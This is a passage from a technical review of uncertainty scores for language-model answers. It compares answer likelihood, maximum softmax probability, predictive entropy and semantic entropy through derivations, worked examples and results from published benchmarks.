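| News articles, 40 subjects (Reuters) | 7.6% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
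| Parts of speech, newspaper text | 3.7% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Parts of speech, tweets | 12.6% | 0.89 | 0.69 |

The last column shows that the probabilities were poor estimates of the chance that a prediction was right. The digit classifier gave its mistakes an average probability of 0.86, and it gave its predictions on random noise a probability of 0.91. The ranking was still good because right predictions usually had even higher probabilities than mistakes.

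Hendrycks and Gimpel also scored examples by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the classifier's output distribution from the uniform distribution. With a fixed number of classes $K$, this equals $\ln K$ minus the entropy, so it ranks examples exactly as entropy does. Its AUROCs were highly correlated with those of the top probability. This is an early version of the result for language models, though no sampling was needed because the classifier outputs its full distribution.

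They expected others to improve on their baseline, and a method of their own beat it on some tasks. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called it a general-purpose baseline that is "nontrivial to surpass". The survey was discussing a related use of the score, detecting inputs unlike the training data.

### Where entropy and MSP come from

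Aichberger and colleagues derive both measures from a single framework. A scoring rule assigns a penalty $S(p, y')$ to a predicted distribution $p$ when the outcome is $y'$. It is proper if a forecaster can't lower the expected penalty by reporting anything other than the true distribution.

Let $p_w$ be the distribution of the model in use and $y'$ an answer drawn from it. Other settings of the model's parameters would also be compatible with the training data, and $p_{\tilde w}$ is the distribution under one of them. The researchers define total uncertainty as the average penalty for $p_{\tilde w}$ over the answers $y'$ and the settings $\tilde w$, with better-supported settings counting for more. Adding and subtracting the penalty for $p_w$ splits this into two parts:

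$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[S(p_{\tilde w}, y')\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[S(p_w, y')\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[S(p_{\tilde w}, y') - S(p_w, y')\right]$$

Uncertainty about an answer has two parts. The first is the uncertainty in the model's own output. The second comes from doubt about whether the model has the right parameters. Nobody can compute this second part for a network with billions of parameters, so researchers usually leave it out.

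The first part depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score, $S(p, y') = -\log p(y')$, has the predictive entropy as its average over the model's own answers. Applied to groups of answers with the same meaning, it gives semantic entropy. The zero-one score charges 1 if the outcome differs from the most likely answer $y^*$ and 0 if it matches. Its average is the probability of drawing some other answer:

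$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\left[S_{0\text{-}1}(p_w, y')\right] = 1 - p_w(y^*)$$

This is one minus the MSP.

Aichberger and colleagues give a different version of the zero-one score, which equals $1 - p(y')$ when the outcome is the most likely answer and zero otherwise. Taken literally, this averages to $p(y^*)(1 - p(y^*))$, which is 0.09 both for a top answer at 0.9 and for one at 0.1, so it would be useless for ranking. In the appendix, they get $1 - p(y^*)$ by treating the average as if it were just the score for the top answer. The ordinary zero-one loss gives the same result without that step, so the conclusion stands.

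The derivation shows that both measures have a sound basis, but which one is better depends on the task. When researchers mark each answer right or wrong, every wrong answer counts the same, as under the zero-one loss. Entropy would be the natural choice if the model had to report a whole distribution and were graded with the logarithmic score.

The zero-one score also works on meanings, where it equals one minus the probability of the most likely group of equivalent answers. In the Paris example, this is 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. Aichberger and colleagues leave open whether there is a way to estimate the group's probability with little computation. This question matters only when an answer has several wordings.

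### How far entropy can depart from the top probability

The min-entropy never exceeds the predictive entropy, because entropy is the average of $-\log P(y \mid x)$ over the model's answers and the most likely answer has the smallest value of all:

$$-\log P(y^* \mid x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\left[-\log P(y^* \mid x)\right] \le \sum_y P(y \mid x)\left[-\log P(y \mid x)\right]$$

The two are equal only when every answer the model might give is equally probable. A low top probability therefore forces the entropy to be high. The reverse doesn't hold, as splitting the entropy into two parts makes clear. Write $p_1$ for the top probability and $H_{\text{rest}}$ for the entropy of the other answers after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one:

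$$H = h(p_1) + (1 - p_1)\,H_{\text{rest}}, \qquad h(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The first term depends only on the top answer's probability. The second measures how scattered the alternatives are, which under the assumptions above has no bearing on whether the top answer is right.

With two possible answers there is only one alternative, so $H_{\text{rest}}$ is zero and $H = h(p_1)$. The top probability is at least 0.5, and

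$$h'(p) = \ln\frac{1-p}{p} < 0 \quad \text{for } p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Entropy therefore always falls as the top probability rises. The two scores rank any set of two-answer questions identically, so their AUROC and PRR are the same. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated, because the proof doesn't depend on which answer is right. The film-review classifier in the table above has two classes, so entropy would also have scored 0.82.

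Having more possible answers doesn't necessarily change how questions rank. If every question has $K$ possible answers and the $K-1$ alternatives are always equally likely, entropy is $h(p_1) + (1-p_1)\ln(K-1)$, which also falls as $p_1$ rises from $1/K$ to 1. The rankings can differ only when the alternatives are more scattered on some questions than on others, as in these four invented distributions.

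| Distribution over answers | Top probability | Min-entropy (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one at 0.8, twenty at 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| one at 0.5, ten at 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.84 |

In the last two rows, the top answer has the same chance of being right, but the entropy is 0.69 in one and 1.84 in the other because the model has two candidates in the first and eleven in the second. That difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether to trust the answer. The top row also has a higher entropy than the even split, even though its answer is right 80% of the time and the even split's is right half the time.

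How much it matters when entropy misorders two questions depends on the pair. For the first and third rows, the first row's answer is the only right one 40% of the time and the third row's only 10% of the time, so entropy's order is usually wrong. Entropy also misorders an even split between two answers (entropy 0.69) and a question with one answer at 0.55 and nine at 0.05 (entropy 1.68). In that pair, though, the second question's top answer is the only right one 27.5% of the time, against 22.5% for the first, so the error matters little. Many reversals will be similarly minor, since scattered alternatives are less able to outweigh a large difference in top probability. This is one reason a theoretically inferior score can perform almost as well as the best one.

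There are limits on how far apart the two can be. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, studied the relation between the probability of error and equivocation, which is the entropy that remains after an observation. They began with two hypotheses and extended the results to any finite number. For a calibrated model with $K$ possible answers, the entropy in nats satisfies

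$$2\ln 2\,(1-p_1) \;\le\; H \;\le\; h(p_1) + (1-p_1)\ln(K-1)$$

The upper limit follows from the split above, because the entropy of $K-1$ alternatives is at most $\ln(K-1)$. For the lower limit, if $p_1$ is at least 0.5, $h(p_1)$ lies on or above the straight line on the left, because $h$ is concave and meets the line at 0.5 and 1. If $p_1$ is below 0.5, the min-entropy already exceeds the line.

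Low entropy is reliable because of the lower limit. At an entropy of 0.2 nats, the top answer is wrong at most 14% of the time. High entropy is much less informative, because it can come from a doubtful top answer or from a long list of unlikely alternatives. This fits the finding that likelihood beat predictive entropy in all twelve short-answer settings, although differences in wording and sampling error must have contributed as well.

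### Which answer's probability to use

The theory concerns the probability of the answer the model gives, or of its most likely answer. Aichberger and colleagues tested likelihoods of answers produced in other ways, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on short TriviaQA answers. For each question, they produced one string by greedy decoding, by beam search with various beam widths, or by sampling at various temperatures, and used its negative log-likelihood as the uncertainty score. The sampling-based scores stayed the same throughout, which suggests that the graded answer also stayed the same.

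Likelihoods from sampled strings did significantly worse than those from greedy decoding. Beam search did slightly better than greedy decoding, but the researchers judged the gain too small to justify the extra compute.

Sampled strings fail because the negative log-likelihood of one random draw is a single-sample estimate of predictive entropy, which is the average over all draws. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.9 and "Lyon" with probability 0.1. The greedy score is always 0.11 nats. A sampled string scores 0.11 nine times out of ten and 2.30 the tenth time, which averages to the entropy of 0.33. One in ten questions like this would look extremely doubtful just because of an unlucky draw. Lower temperatures reduce the problem because the draw is more often the greedy answer.

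Likelihood can still be a good score for a sampled answer, as long as it is the likelihood of that same answer. If the model replies "Lyon", which has a probability of 0.1, then 0.1 is the correct measure of how far to trust the reply.

When the same researchers graded five-beam answers instead of greedy ones, the AUROC of likelihood rose by about 0.005 on average across the twelve short-answer settings, with changes ranging from −0.009 to +0.013. In their simulations, greedy decoding found the most likely string in every setting except one, where a beam of two was enough. The simulated answers were two to four tokens long, about the length of a typical short answer, so they provide little evidence about longer ones.

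### When the probabilities are in the wrong order

Real models aren't perfectly calibrated, but overconfidence doesn't harm the ranking as long as correct answers still get higher probabilities than wrong ones. The classifiers that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested gave their errors high probabilities, but generally gave correct answers even higher ones.

Likelihood can rank answers in the wrong order when the model is more overconfident about some questions than about others. Suppose it gives its answers about sport a probability of 0.9 and gets 60% of them right, while it gives its answers about history 0.7 and gets 80% right. Likelihood then ranks the sport answers above the history answers. This is the wrong order, because in a pair with one question of each kind, only the history answer is right 32% of the time and only the sport answer is right 12% of the time. An order-preserving recalibration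 curve like the one Vashurin and colleagues fitted can't fix this, because the same curve applies to all questions.

Chow's rule has the same problem. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes several rejection thresholds related to the classes in the data. The equivalent for a language model would be a separate threshold for each kind of question, which requires knowing the kinds in advance and having answers marked right or wrong for each.

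Entropy doesn't necessarily help here. If there are only two candidate answers, it ranks questions in the same order as likelihood, so it makes the same mistake about sport and history. It can do better when questions with the same top probability differ in both their number of rival answers and the model's accuracy. Suppose the model's top answer has probability 0.5 on a set of questions and is right on half of them, so the top probability is calibrated. Half of these questions have a single rival answer, and the model gets 60% of them right. The other half have ten scattered rivals, and it gets 40% right. Likelihood is the same for both groups, but entropy is higher for the second, so it can separate them.

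This is why the optimality argument needs the strict form of calibration. The usual form covers only the top probability, so other scores could still add information. Scattered alternatives might well be a sign that a model is guessing, which would fit semantic entropy's small lead on some instruction-tuned models. Other explanations would fit too, and neither of the two direct comparisons tested this one. In Fadeeva and colleagues' study, MSP collapsed to nearly random ranking on beam-search answers, so that failure must also involve likelihoods that don't track the chance of being right.

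### Questions with several right answers

A model asked to name a prime number below 10 may answer 2, 3, 5 or 7 with probability 0.25 each. The negative log-likelihood of any one answer is then 1.39 nats, and the semantic entropy is also 1.39 nats because the four numbers mean different things. Both scores indicate high uncertainty, even though all four answers are correct.

The optimality argument assumes that only one answer can be right, so the chances of being right add up to one over all the answers, just as the model's probabilities do. It fails for the primes, where four answers are right and the chances add up to four. No formula that uses only the model's probabilities can fix this, because a model guessing among four candidates for a question with one right answer could have exactly the same distribution, with a 25% chance of being right. Telling the two cases apart takes some knowledge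 of the question.

Ilia and Aziz (2024) argue against semantic entropy in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*. One example is the question "What is a date?", which has several reasonable answers because "date" has several meanings. One hypothetical model spreads its probability evenly over different acceptable meanings. Another spreads it just as evenly but includes answers that make no sense. Semantic entropy is the same for both.

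PROBAR is a proposed measure of the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer. It draws ten answers, uses a separate classifier to judge whether each one adequately answers the question, and reports the share that pass. In the primes example, PROBAR would be 1.

The tests used four sizes of OPT, a family of open models from 2022, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. The most relevant question set is Abg-COQA, which has questions about a passage, some of them ambiguous. In one passage, a girl's mother finds a red book and later a green one, and the question is what colour the book was. The other tests were 1,070 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, which the model answers from memory, and predicting the next word of a text. The score was used to predict whether the model's greedy answer was acceptable, except in the next-word task, which used a sampled word.

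PROBAR generally had a higher AUROC than entropy, semantic entropy and a method that asks the model whether its answer is plausible. On AmbigQA, it had the highest AUROC for every model size except 13 billion parameters. The sampled answers on AmbigQA differed mostly in wording, so the models seldom gave the several answers that the questions allowed.

Part of PROBAR's advantage may come from the classifier. For AmbigQA, this was a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model that judged each answer from its training data. It may have known more than the smaller OPT models. For Abg-COQA, it was a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model that could read the passage. Judged against hand labels, 66% to 76% of the answers the classifier accepted were adequate, and it accepted 71% to 80% of the adequate ones. Even with these errors, PROBAR beat semantic entropy computed from hand-grouped answers on 50 hand-labelled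 questions, so better grouping wouldn't have closed the gap.

Ilia and Aziz also used an unusual version of semantic entropy, dividing it by the largest value it could take given the number of groups in the sample. An even split between two meanings then counts as just as uncertain as ten answers with ten different meanings. This may have weakened the baseline. They didn't test likelihood, although the example of the primes shows that it has the same weakness as semantic entropy.

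### Wrong answers that the model repeats

Answer likelihood and semantic entropy can both indicate low uncertainty about a wrong answer when the model has learned something false. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might answer "Sydney" with probability 0.98 and "Canberra" with probability 0.02. The negative log-likelihood of "Sydney" is 0.02 nats and the semantic entropy is 0.10, so both scores are very low. Ten samples would all be "Sydney" about 82% of the time, and frequency-only semantic entropy and the consistency scores would then be exactly zero. Drawing more samples would estimate the model's probabilities more precisely but wouldn't reveal the error. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that a low uncertainty score doesn't guarantee a correct answer, particularly when the training data is consistent but inaccurate.

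Any method that catches confident errors needs information from outside the distribution, which PROBAR gets from the classifier. PROBAR also did better than semantic entropy on the unambiguous Abg-COQA questions, where semantic entropy ought to work well. Ilia and Aziz attribute this to PROBAR's ability to detect confident errors. This test set had only 123 questions, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

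Confident errors also help explain why likelihood and semantic entropy get such similar results. Both are computed from the same distribution, so when the model is sure of a wrong answer, both miss the error. These shared failures reduce the difference between the scores' AUROCs. Suppose 30% of a model's wrong answers are confident errors, and both scores correctly rank only 40% of the pairs that match one of these errors with a right answer. For the other 70% of wrong answers, one score ranks 90% of pairs correctly and the other 87%. The overall AUROCs are 0.750 and 0.729, so a gap of 0.030 on the other errors shrinks to 0.021 overall. If confident errors made up 60% of the wrong answers, the overall gap would be 0.012.

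## Why grouping by meaning changes little when an answer has one wording

Ranking answers by likelihood is optimal only if each answer has a single wording. Kuhn and colleagues designed semantic entropy for models that spread their probability over several wordings of the same answer. The benefit of grouping answers by meaning therefore depends on how much of a model's uncertainty is about wording. An exact formula gives this amount, which is small for short answers because they can be worded in few ways.

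### Entropy of meaning and entropy of wording

Each string $y$ expresses one meaning $c$. The model's probability for the string is therefore the probability of the meaning times the probability of that wording given the meaning:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid c, x)$$

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum. Averaging both sides over the model's answers gives

$$H(Y \mid x) = H(C \mid x) + H(Y \mid C, x)$$

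$$H(Y \mid C, x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\left[-\sum_{y \in c} P(y \mid c, x)\log P(y \mid c, x)\right]$$

The left side is predictive entropy, $H(C \mid x)$ is semantic entropy, and $H(Y \mid C, x)$ is the entropy of the wording given the meaning, averaged over meanings.

In the Paris example, "Paris" has 0.60 of the 0.85 probability that belongs to its meaning, or 71%, and "Paris, France" has the other 29%. The entropy of that split is 0.61 nats, and weighting it by 0.85 gives 0.51. "Lyon" adds nothing because it has only one wording. The entropy over wordings, 0.94, is therefore the entropy over meanings, 0.42, plus 0.51, up to rounding.

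Wording entropy is zero when every meaning has a single string. Predictive entropy and semantic entropy are then equal on every question, so grouping by meaning can't change the ranking.

Grouping also leaves the ranking unchanged when answers have several wordings, as long as wording entropy is the same for every question. For example, if a model ends half its answers to every question with a full stop and half without, predictive entropy is always 0.69 nats higher than semantic entropy, but both rank the questions identically. Grouping therefore helps only to the extent that wording entropy varies between questions.

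The negative log-likelihood of a single answer also splits into a part from meaning and a part from wording. For the greedy answer "Paris", it is 0.51 nats, of which 0.16 comes from the meaning and 0.35 from the choice of wording. Within a meaning, the most probable wording never has a higher negative log-probability than the average wording, and greedy decoding usually finds it. The likelihood of a greedy answer therefore tends to contain less noise from wording than predictive entropy does, which may help explain why it did better than predictive entropy in Aichberger and colleagues' tests.

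### What keeps the wording fixed

Some answers have almost no room for variation in wording. A year is four digits, a multiple-choice answer is one letter, and an arithmetic answer is a number. Names vary a little more, because a person may go by a surname, a full name or initials.

The prompts in these experiments reduce the variation further. Vashurin and colleagues put five solved examples before each question from TriviaQA and MMLU. For CoQA, they included the earlier questions in the conversation. A base model continues the pattern in its prompt, so if the examples answer with a bare name, "It's Paris" becomes unlikely. Vashurin and colleagues also capped answer length at the 99th percentile of reference answer lengths in the training set. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) asked for an answer "as briefly as possible" and normally gave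 five examples as well.

Kuhn and colleagues motivate semantic entropy with two full sentences that mean the same thing, "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". A prompt with solved short-answer examples discourages full sentences, so it removes much of the uncertainty about wording before anyone computes a score. Ordinary chats have no solved examples, and the model often replies in a whole sentence, so semantic entropy may be more useful there than on the usual question sets.

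A model may word the same answer differently even when the prompt is strict, for example "Beatles" or "the Beatles", "8" or "eight", "JFK" or "John F. Kennedy", and "Paris" or "Paris, France". Raveendran and colleagues lowercase all answers, delete articles and standardise the characters before comparing them, which removes the simplest of these differences.

### How variants split an answer's probability

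Kuhn and colleagues compare two invented distributions for the capital of France. In the first, the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. In the second, it answers "Paris" with 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Predictive entropy is 0.94 nats for both, while semantic entropy is 0.94 for the first and 0.33 for the second.

MSP is 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them either. If the model is calibrated over meanings, "Paris" is right half the time in one case and 90% of the time in the other.

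Splitting an answer's probability among several wordings puts two questions in the wrong order only if it lowers that answer's likelihood below the other's. Suppose the model answers another question with "1867" at probability 0.70 and has no other wording for that year. Likelihood ranks this answer above "Paris", which has probability 0.60, although the meaning Paris has probability 0.85. Only the Paris answer is right 25.5% of the time, and only the year is right 10.5% of the time, so when exactly one is right, likelihood usually favors the wrong one. If the year had probability 0.55, likelihood would rank the two correctly despite the split.

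Where the variants diverge also matters. "Paris" and "Paris, France" begin with the same token, so that token's probability of 0.85 covers the whole meaning. "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" diverge at the start. Suppose a model gives "Nixon" 0.40, "John F. Kennedy" 0.35 and "JFK" 0.25, each with a different first token. Greedy decoding then answers "Nixon", although Kennedy has 0.60 in total. The likelihood of 0.40 is a fair measure of how much to trust "Nixon". The split between wordings affects the choice of answer, which a better uncertainty score for "Nixon" wouldn't correct.

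### Answers of a single token

When the answer is one letter, its likelihood is the probability of one token, and the model computes the probabilities of the other letters at the same step. If A has probability 0.70, B 0.15, C 0.10 and D 0.05, the entropy is 0.91 nats. Each letter has a different meaning, so the semantic entropy is also 0.91 nats. Drawing ten samples would only estimate probabilities that the model has already computed.

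Vashurin and colleagues tested this kind of question with MMLU, using the base versions of Stable LM 2 (12 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B. The next table compares PRR on MMLU and on two sets of free-text questions. Each cell lists the Stable LM score first, then the Mistral score. SentenceSAR is a softer form of grouping. For each sampled answer, it adds the probabilities of the other samples, weighted by their similarity to that answer, to the answer's own probability. It then averages the negative logarithms of these sums.

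| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.33 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.17 / 0.35 | 0.46 / 0.52 | 0.24 / 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.26 / 0.29 |
| SentenceSAR | 0.39 / 0.43 | 0.58 / 0.66 | 0.34 / 0.35 |

On MMLU, MSP ranked first among the scores for Stable LM and second for Mistral, 0.01 behind claim-conditioned probability. That method replaces each token with its most likely alternatives and uses an entailment model to check whether the meaning changes. Like MSP, it needs only one answer. Vashurin and colleagues attribute the weakness of the sampling scores to the few options and very short answers, which leave little diversity to measure.

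That explains why sampling adds nothing, but not why it does so much worse than MSP on Stable LM. The model's formatting may be part of the reason. If all answers had the same number of tokens, MSP and perplexity would rank them identically, and on Mistral both score 0.47. On Stable LM, MSP scores 0.52 and perplexity scores 0.41, so the number of tokens must have varied. Stray tokens around the letter could therefore account for some of the 0.30 gap between MSP and semantic entropy. The 0.08 gap on Mistral is probably a better estimate of the difference for one-token answers.

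In the table, replacing predictive entropy with semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, adds 0.04 to 0.05 on MMLU, 0.06 to 0.07 on TriviaQA and 0.02 to 0.03 on CoQA. The gain on MMLU should be zero if each letter has only one wording. Formatting may explain it, or the estimator may count repeated samples more than once when it adds up a group. The gains are modest, and semantic entropy still performs worse than MSP in all six comparisons.

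The same benchmark also sorts results by output length, pooling both models and all the question answering, translation and summarisation tasks. For outputs of one or two characters, semantic entropy scored 0.64 and predictive entropy 0.62. The gain from grouping rose to 0.06 at three to six characters and 0.09 at seven to 24, as one would expect if longer answers had more wordings. MSP still scored slightly higher than semantic entropy in that last range (0.67 against 0.66).

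Replacing word overlap with entailment in the degree-matrix score gives a similar result. On Stable LM, it clearly raised PRR on the free-text questions, from 0.57 to 0.63 on TriviaQA and from 0.30 to 0.37 on CoQA, but barely changed it on MMLU, where the answers are letters (0.33 to 0.35).

Vashurin and colleagues also tested instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o-mini, using only their text output. On MMLU, asking these models to state their confidence worked notably better than the sampling scores. They did not include likelihood in that test, so the result doesn't show whether stated confidence would beat it.

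### Miscalibrated letters that still rank answers

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) studied single-token probabilities in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. They used multiple-choice questions because each has exactly one correct answer, with no alternative phrasings to handle. They tested 14 chat models on MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. Each model answered about 21,000 questions under each of two prompts, for almost 600,000 responses in all.

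The prompt asked for a letter and a full stop. The researchers decoded greedily, found the letter in the reply and recorded that token's probability. Any words before the letter affected the score only as context for the letter. They marked the 0.3% of replies without a recognisable answer as wrong and gave them a probability of zero.

The probabilities were consistently too high, but in 99 of 100 tests on the ten most accurate models they still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, at a strict significance level. For the four weakest models, they did so in only 20 of 40 tests. The next table covers six of the models. Its last two columns show total points per 100 questions, where a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses two and an abstention earns none. A model abstained when the probability of its chosen letter fell below a threshold that the researchers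 set using 20 marked questions.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Points, always answering | Points, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | −112.9 | −2.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 | −24.3 | 10.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | 60.0 | 65.2 |

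Across the 14 models, AUROC rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83), while calibration error had no clear relation to accuracy (−0.21). Plaut and colleagues infer that ranking will improve as models become more capable and that calibration won't. This is weak evidence for a forecast, because the models were all released by 2024 and many come from the same families. Equally accurate models can also differ in AUROC. GPT-3.5 Turbo's is 0.16 higher than SOLAR's, so abstaining helps GPT-3.5 Turbo far more.

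Average AUROC was lowest on WinoGrande, at 0.579, although the models were about as accurate on it as on the other question sets. Each WinoGrande question asks which of two candidates fills a blank. With only two likely answers, semantic entropy would have given essentially the same ranking as answer likelihood. The AUROC is low because the probabilities track correctness poorly on these questions. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.777 on them, so the two-choice format alone doesn't explain the low average.

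Plaut and colleagues showed that one token's probability helps predict whether an answer is correct, but they did not test entropy or any sampling score. The claim that sampling adds little to that probability is based on the arithmetic above and on the MMLU results.

### When grouping goes wrong

Grouping makes the model look too certain if it merges answers that differ in meaning, and too uncertain if it separates answers that mean the same. The ten draws from the Paris example (six "Paris", three "Paris, France" and one "Lyon") have a frequency-only semantic entropy of 0.33 nats when grouped correctly. If the entailment model separates "Paris" from "Paris, France", the score rises to 0.90. If it puts all three answers together, the score falls to zero.

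If each meaning has only one string, the correct grouping leaves every string on its own, so any merge the entailment model makes is a mistake. For example, two different dates that each have probability 0.5 should give an entropy of 0.69 nats, but if the model wrongly classifies them as equivalent, the entropy falls to zero.

The two-way entailment test also works poorly on short answers. "Paris, France" implies "Paris", but read strictly, "Paris" does not imply "Paris, France". "July 1969" and "1969" have the same problem, and whether they count as the same answer depends on the question. Pairing each answer with the question reduces the problem. Abbasli and colleagues note in their review that earlier work found entailment models had limited ability to detect precise differences in meaning between responses.

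The risk of wrongly separating two wordings of the same answer grows with the same variation that makes grouping useful. Kuhn and colleagues measured an accuracy of 92.7% for their entailment model on TriviaQA, which gives a rough estimate of this risk, assuming that the model's mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair. If ten samples express one answer in ten different wordings, the model must get nine comparisons right, and the chance of at least one mistake is about a half. With three wordings, it must get two right, and the chance falls to 14%. If all ten samples are the same string, no comparison is needed.

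Raveendran and colleagues tried to avoid the entailment model. They turn each question and answer into a vector with a sentence encoder, which places texts with similar meanings close together. They then divide the vectors into groups around representative answers. The algorithm tries different numbers of groups, rejects any division with a loose group, and favours divisions whose groups are compact and well separated. It adds up the likelihoods in each group and computes the entropy as usual.

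The researchers tested four models with 7 billion parameters on five question sets, with ten samples per question. Their method had or tied for the best AUROC in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, but the margins were small. On TriviaQA with the instruction-tuned Falcon, it scored 0.796 against 0.791 for ordinary semantic entropy. Over the ten combinations for that model and the base Llama 2, its average advantage was 0.004, while the reported uncertainty on each AUROC was 0.02 to 0.04. They also tuned two settings of the method on marked answers for each combination.

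The procedure, as described, can't put two different strings into one group when they are the only two, because it uses a single group only if all the vectors are practically identical and otherwise starts from two. Nine answers of "Paris" and one of "Paris, France" would therefore form two groups, as in predictive entropy. The procedure still did about as well as a method that tries to pool all paraphrases. This fits the view that pooling matters little on short answers, although the tuning may have compensated for some of the failures to pool. The study has no likelihood baseline, so it doesn't show how either method compares with MSP.

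### When pooling should help

Pooling answers by meaning should help when some questions allow many wordings and others allow few. Raveendran and colleagues' results for Falcon fit this. Semantic entropy beat predictive entropy by 0.176 AUROC on BioASQ, where biomedical answers often have several names and abbreviations. The two tied on SQuAD, where the answer comes from a supplied passage, and semantic entropy trailed by 0.034 on SVAMP, where the answer is a number. The pattern did not hold for the base Llama 2, where semantic entropy led by 0.025 to 0.037 on all five datasets, including SVAMP.

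Abbasli and colleagues similarly attribute semantic entropy's advantage on Natural Questions to the variety of paraphrases there. In an appendix, they compare semantic entropy with length-averaged likelihood on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On Natural Questions, semantic entropy reduced the calibration error from 0.197 to 0.028 for Llama and from 0.328 to 0.023 for Mistral.

The rankings don't support that explanation well. On Natural Questions, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than likelihood for Llama (0.577 against 0.514) but a much lower one for Mistral (0.510 against 0.633). On TriviaQA, its AUROC was again higher for Llama, by 0.037, and lower for Mistral, by 0.062. A score that gave every question the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy, would have no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.5, which is close to semantic entropy's AUROC for Mistral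 on Natural Questions. Even the AUROC differences deserve little weight because the answers were marked with BLEU.

If wording does vary, the natural replacement for MSP is the zero-one score on meanings, which is one minus the maximum cluster probability (the total probability of the most likely meaning):

$$U_{\text{MCP}}(x) = 1 - \max_c P(c \mid x)$$

The maximum cluster probability is never lower than MSP, because the group containing the most likely string has at least that string's probability. The two are equal when each meaning has only one wording. For Kuhn and colleagues' two invented distributions, the maximum cluster probability is 0.5 when the alternative answer is "Rome" and 0.9 when it is "It's Paris", while MSP is the same for both.

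There are two simple ways to estimate the probability of the most likely meaning from samples. The first adds up the likelihoods of the different strings in the largest group. This gives 0.85 in the Paris example, but the total is too low if some wordings never appear in the samples. The second uses the share of samples in the largest group, which gives 0.9 on the ten draws and needs no token probabilities. LM-Polygraph includes a cruder version, LabelProb, which uses the share of the most frequent string and would give 0.6. If the model answers "Nixon" when most of its probability is on Kennedy, the relevant number is the probability of Nixon, not of the most likely meaning.

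Neither LM-Polygraph nor Fadeeva and colleagues' study reports the maximum cluster probability, but both include scores close to it. SentenceSAR scored 0.02 to 0.06 PRR higher than MSP on TriviaQA and CoQA but lower on MMLU, where there is little to pool. In Fadeeva and colleagues' study, the simplest score that compares the samples with the answer averaged 0.42, against 0.36 for MSP. If similarity were 1 for samples that share the answer's meaning and 0 for all others, the average similarity would be the share of samples that agree with the answer, which estimates the probability of its meaning. Pooling is therefore a plausible reason for the advantage, though real similarity values fall between 0 and 1, and Fadeeva and colleagues didn't separate the effect of pooling from the other differences between the scores.

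## What repeated sampling adds to the likelihood

Some consistency scores beat likelihood on short answers, so repeated sampling can add useful information. It also adds noise, because ten samples give only a rough estimate of probabilities, whereas the model computes the probability of its own answer exactly. A sampling score therefore beats likelihood only if the information it adds about meaning outweighs that noise.

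### How coarse ten samples are

Suppose each answer has only one wording and we sample ten times per run. All ten samples will match in about 60% of runs for an answer with probability 0.95, and in about 90% of runs for an answer with probability 0.99. When this happens, frequency-only semantic entropy is zero for both answers, and so is a consistency score with an ideal entailment model, but likelihood always separates them.

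| Probability of the answer | Negative log-likelihood | Chance that all ten samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 90% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 60% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 35% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 11% |
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.6% |

Suppose the answer to one question has a likelihood of 0.99 and the answer to another has 0.95. The sampling scores tie at zero in 54% of runs. In 36%, samples disagree only with the 0.95 answer, so the scores rank the two correctly. In 6%, samples disagree only with the 0.99 answer, so the ranking is wrong. In the remaining 4%, samples disagree with both answers.

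Frequency-only entropy depends only on how the ten samples divide among meanings. There are 42 possible divisions, but three pairs have the same entropy, so the score can take only 39 values. For example, 4–3–3 and 6–2–1–1 both score 1.09 nats, although the leading answer has 40% of the samples in the first and 60% in the second. The lowest possible values are 0, 0.33, 0.50 and 0.61, so no score falls between 0, when all samples agree, and 0.33, when one differs.

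A simple model shows what this costs in AUROC. Suppose the chance that the model's answer is right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and likelihood equals that chance. Likelihood then has an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.833. Now score each answer by the number $K$ of $M$ samples that agree with it. For right answers, the probability of each value of $K$ is proportional to $K+1$, and for wrong answers to $M+1-K$. Counting ties as half gives

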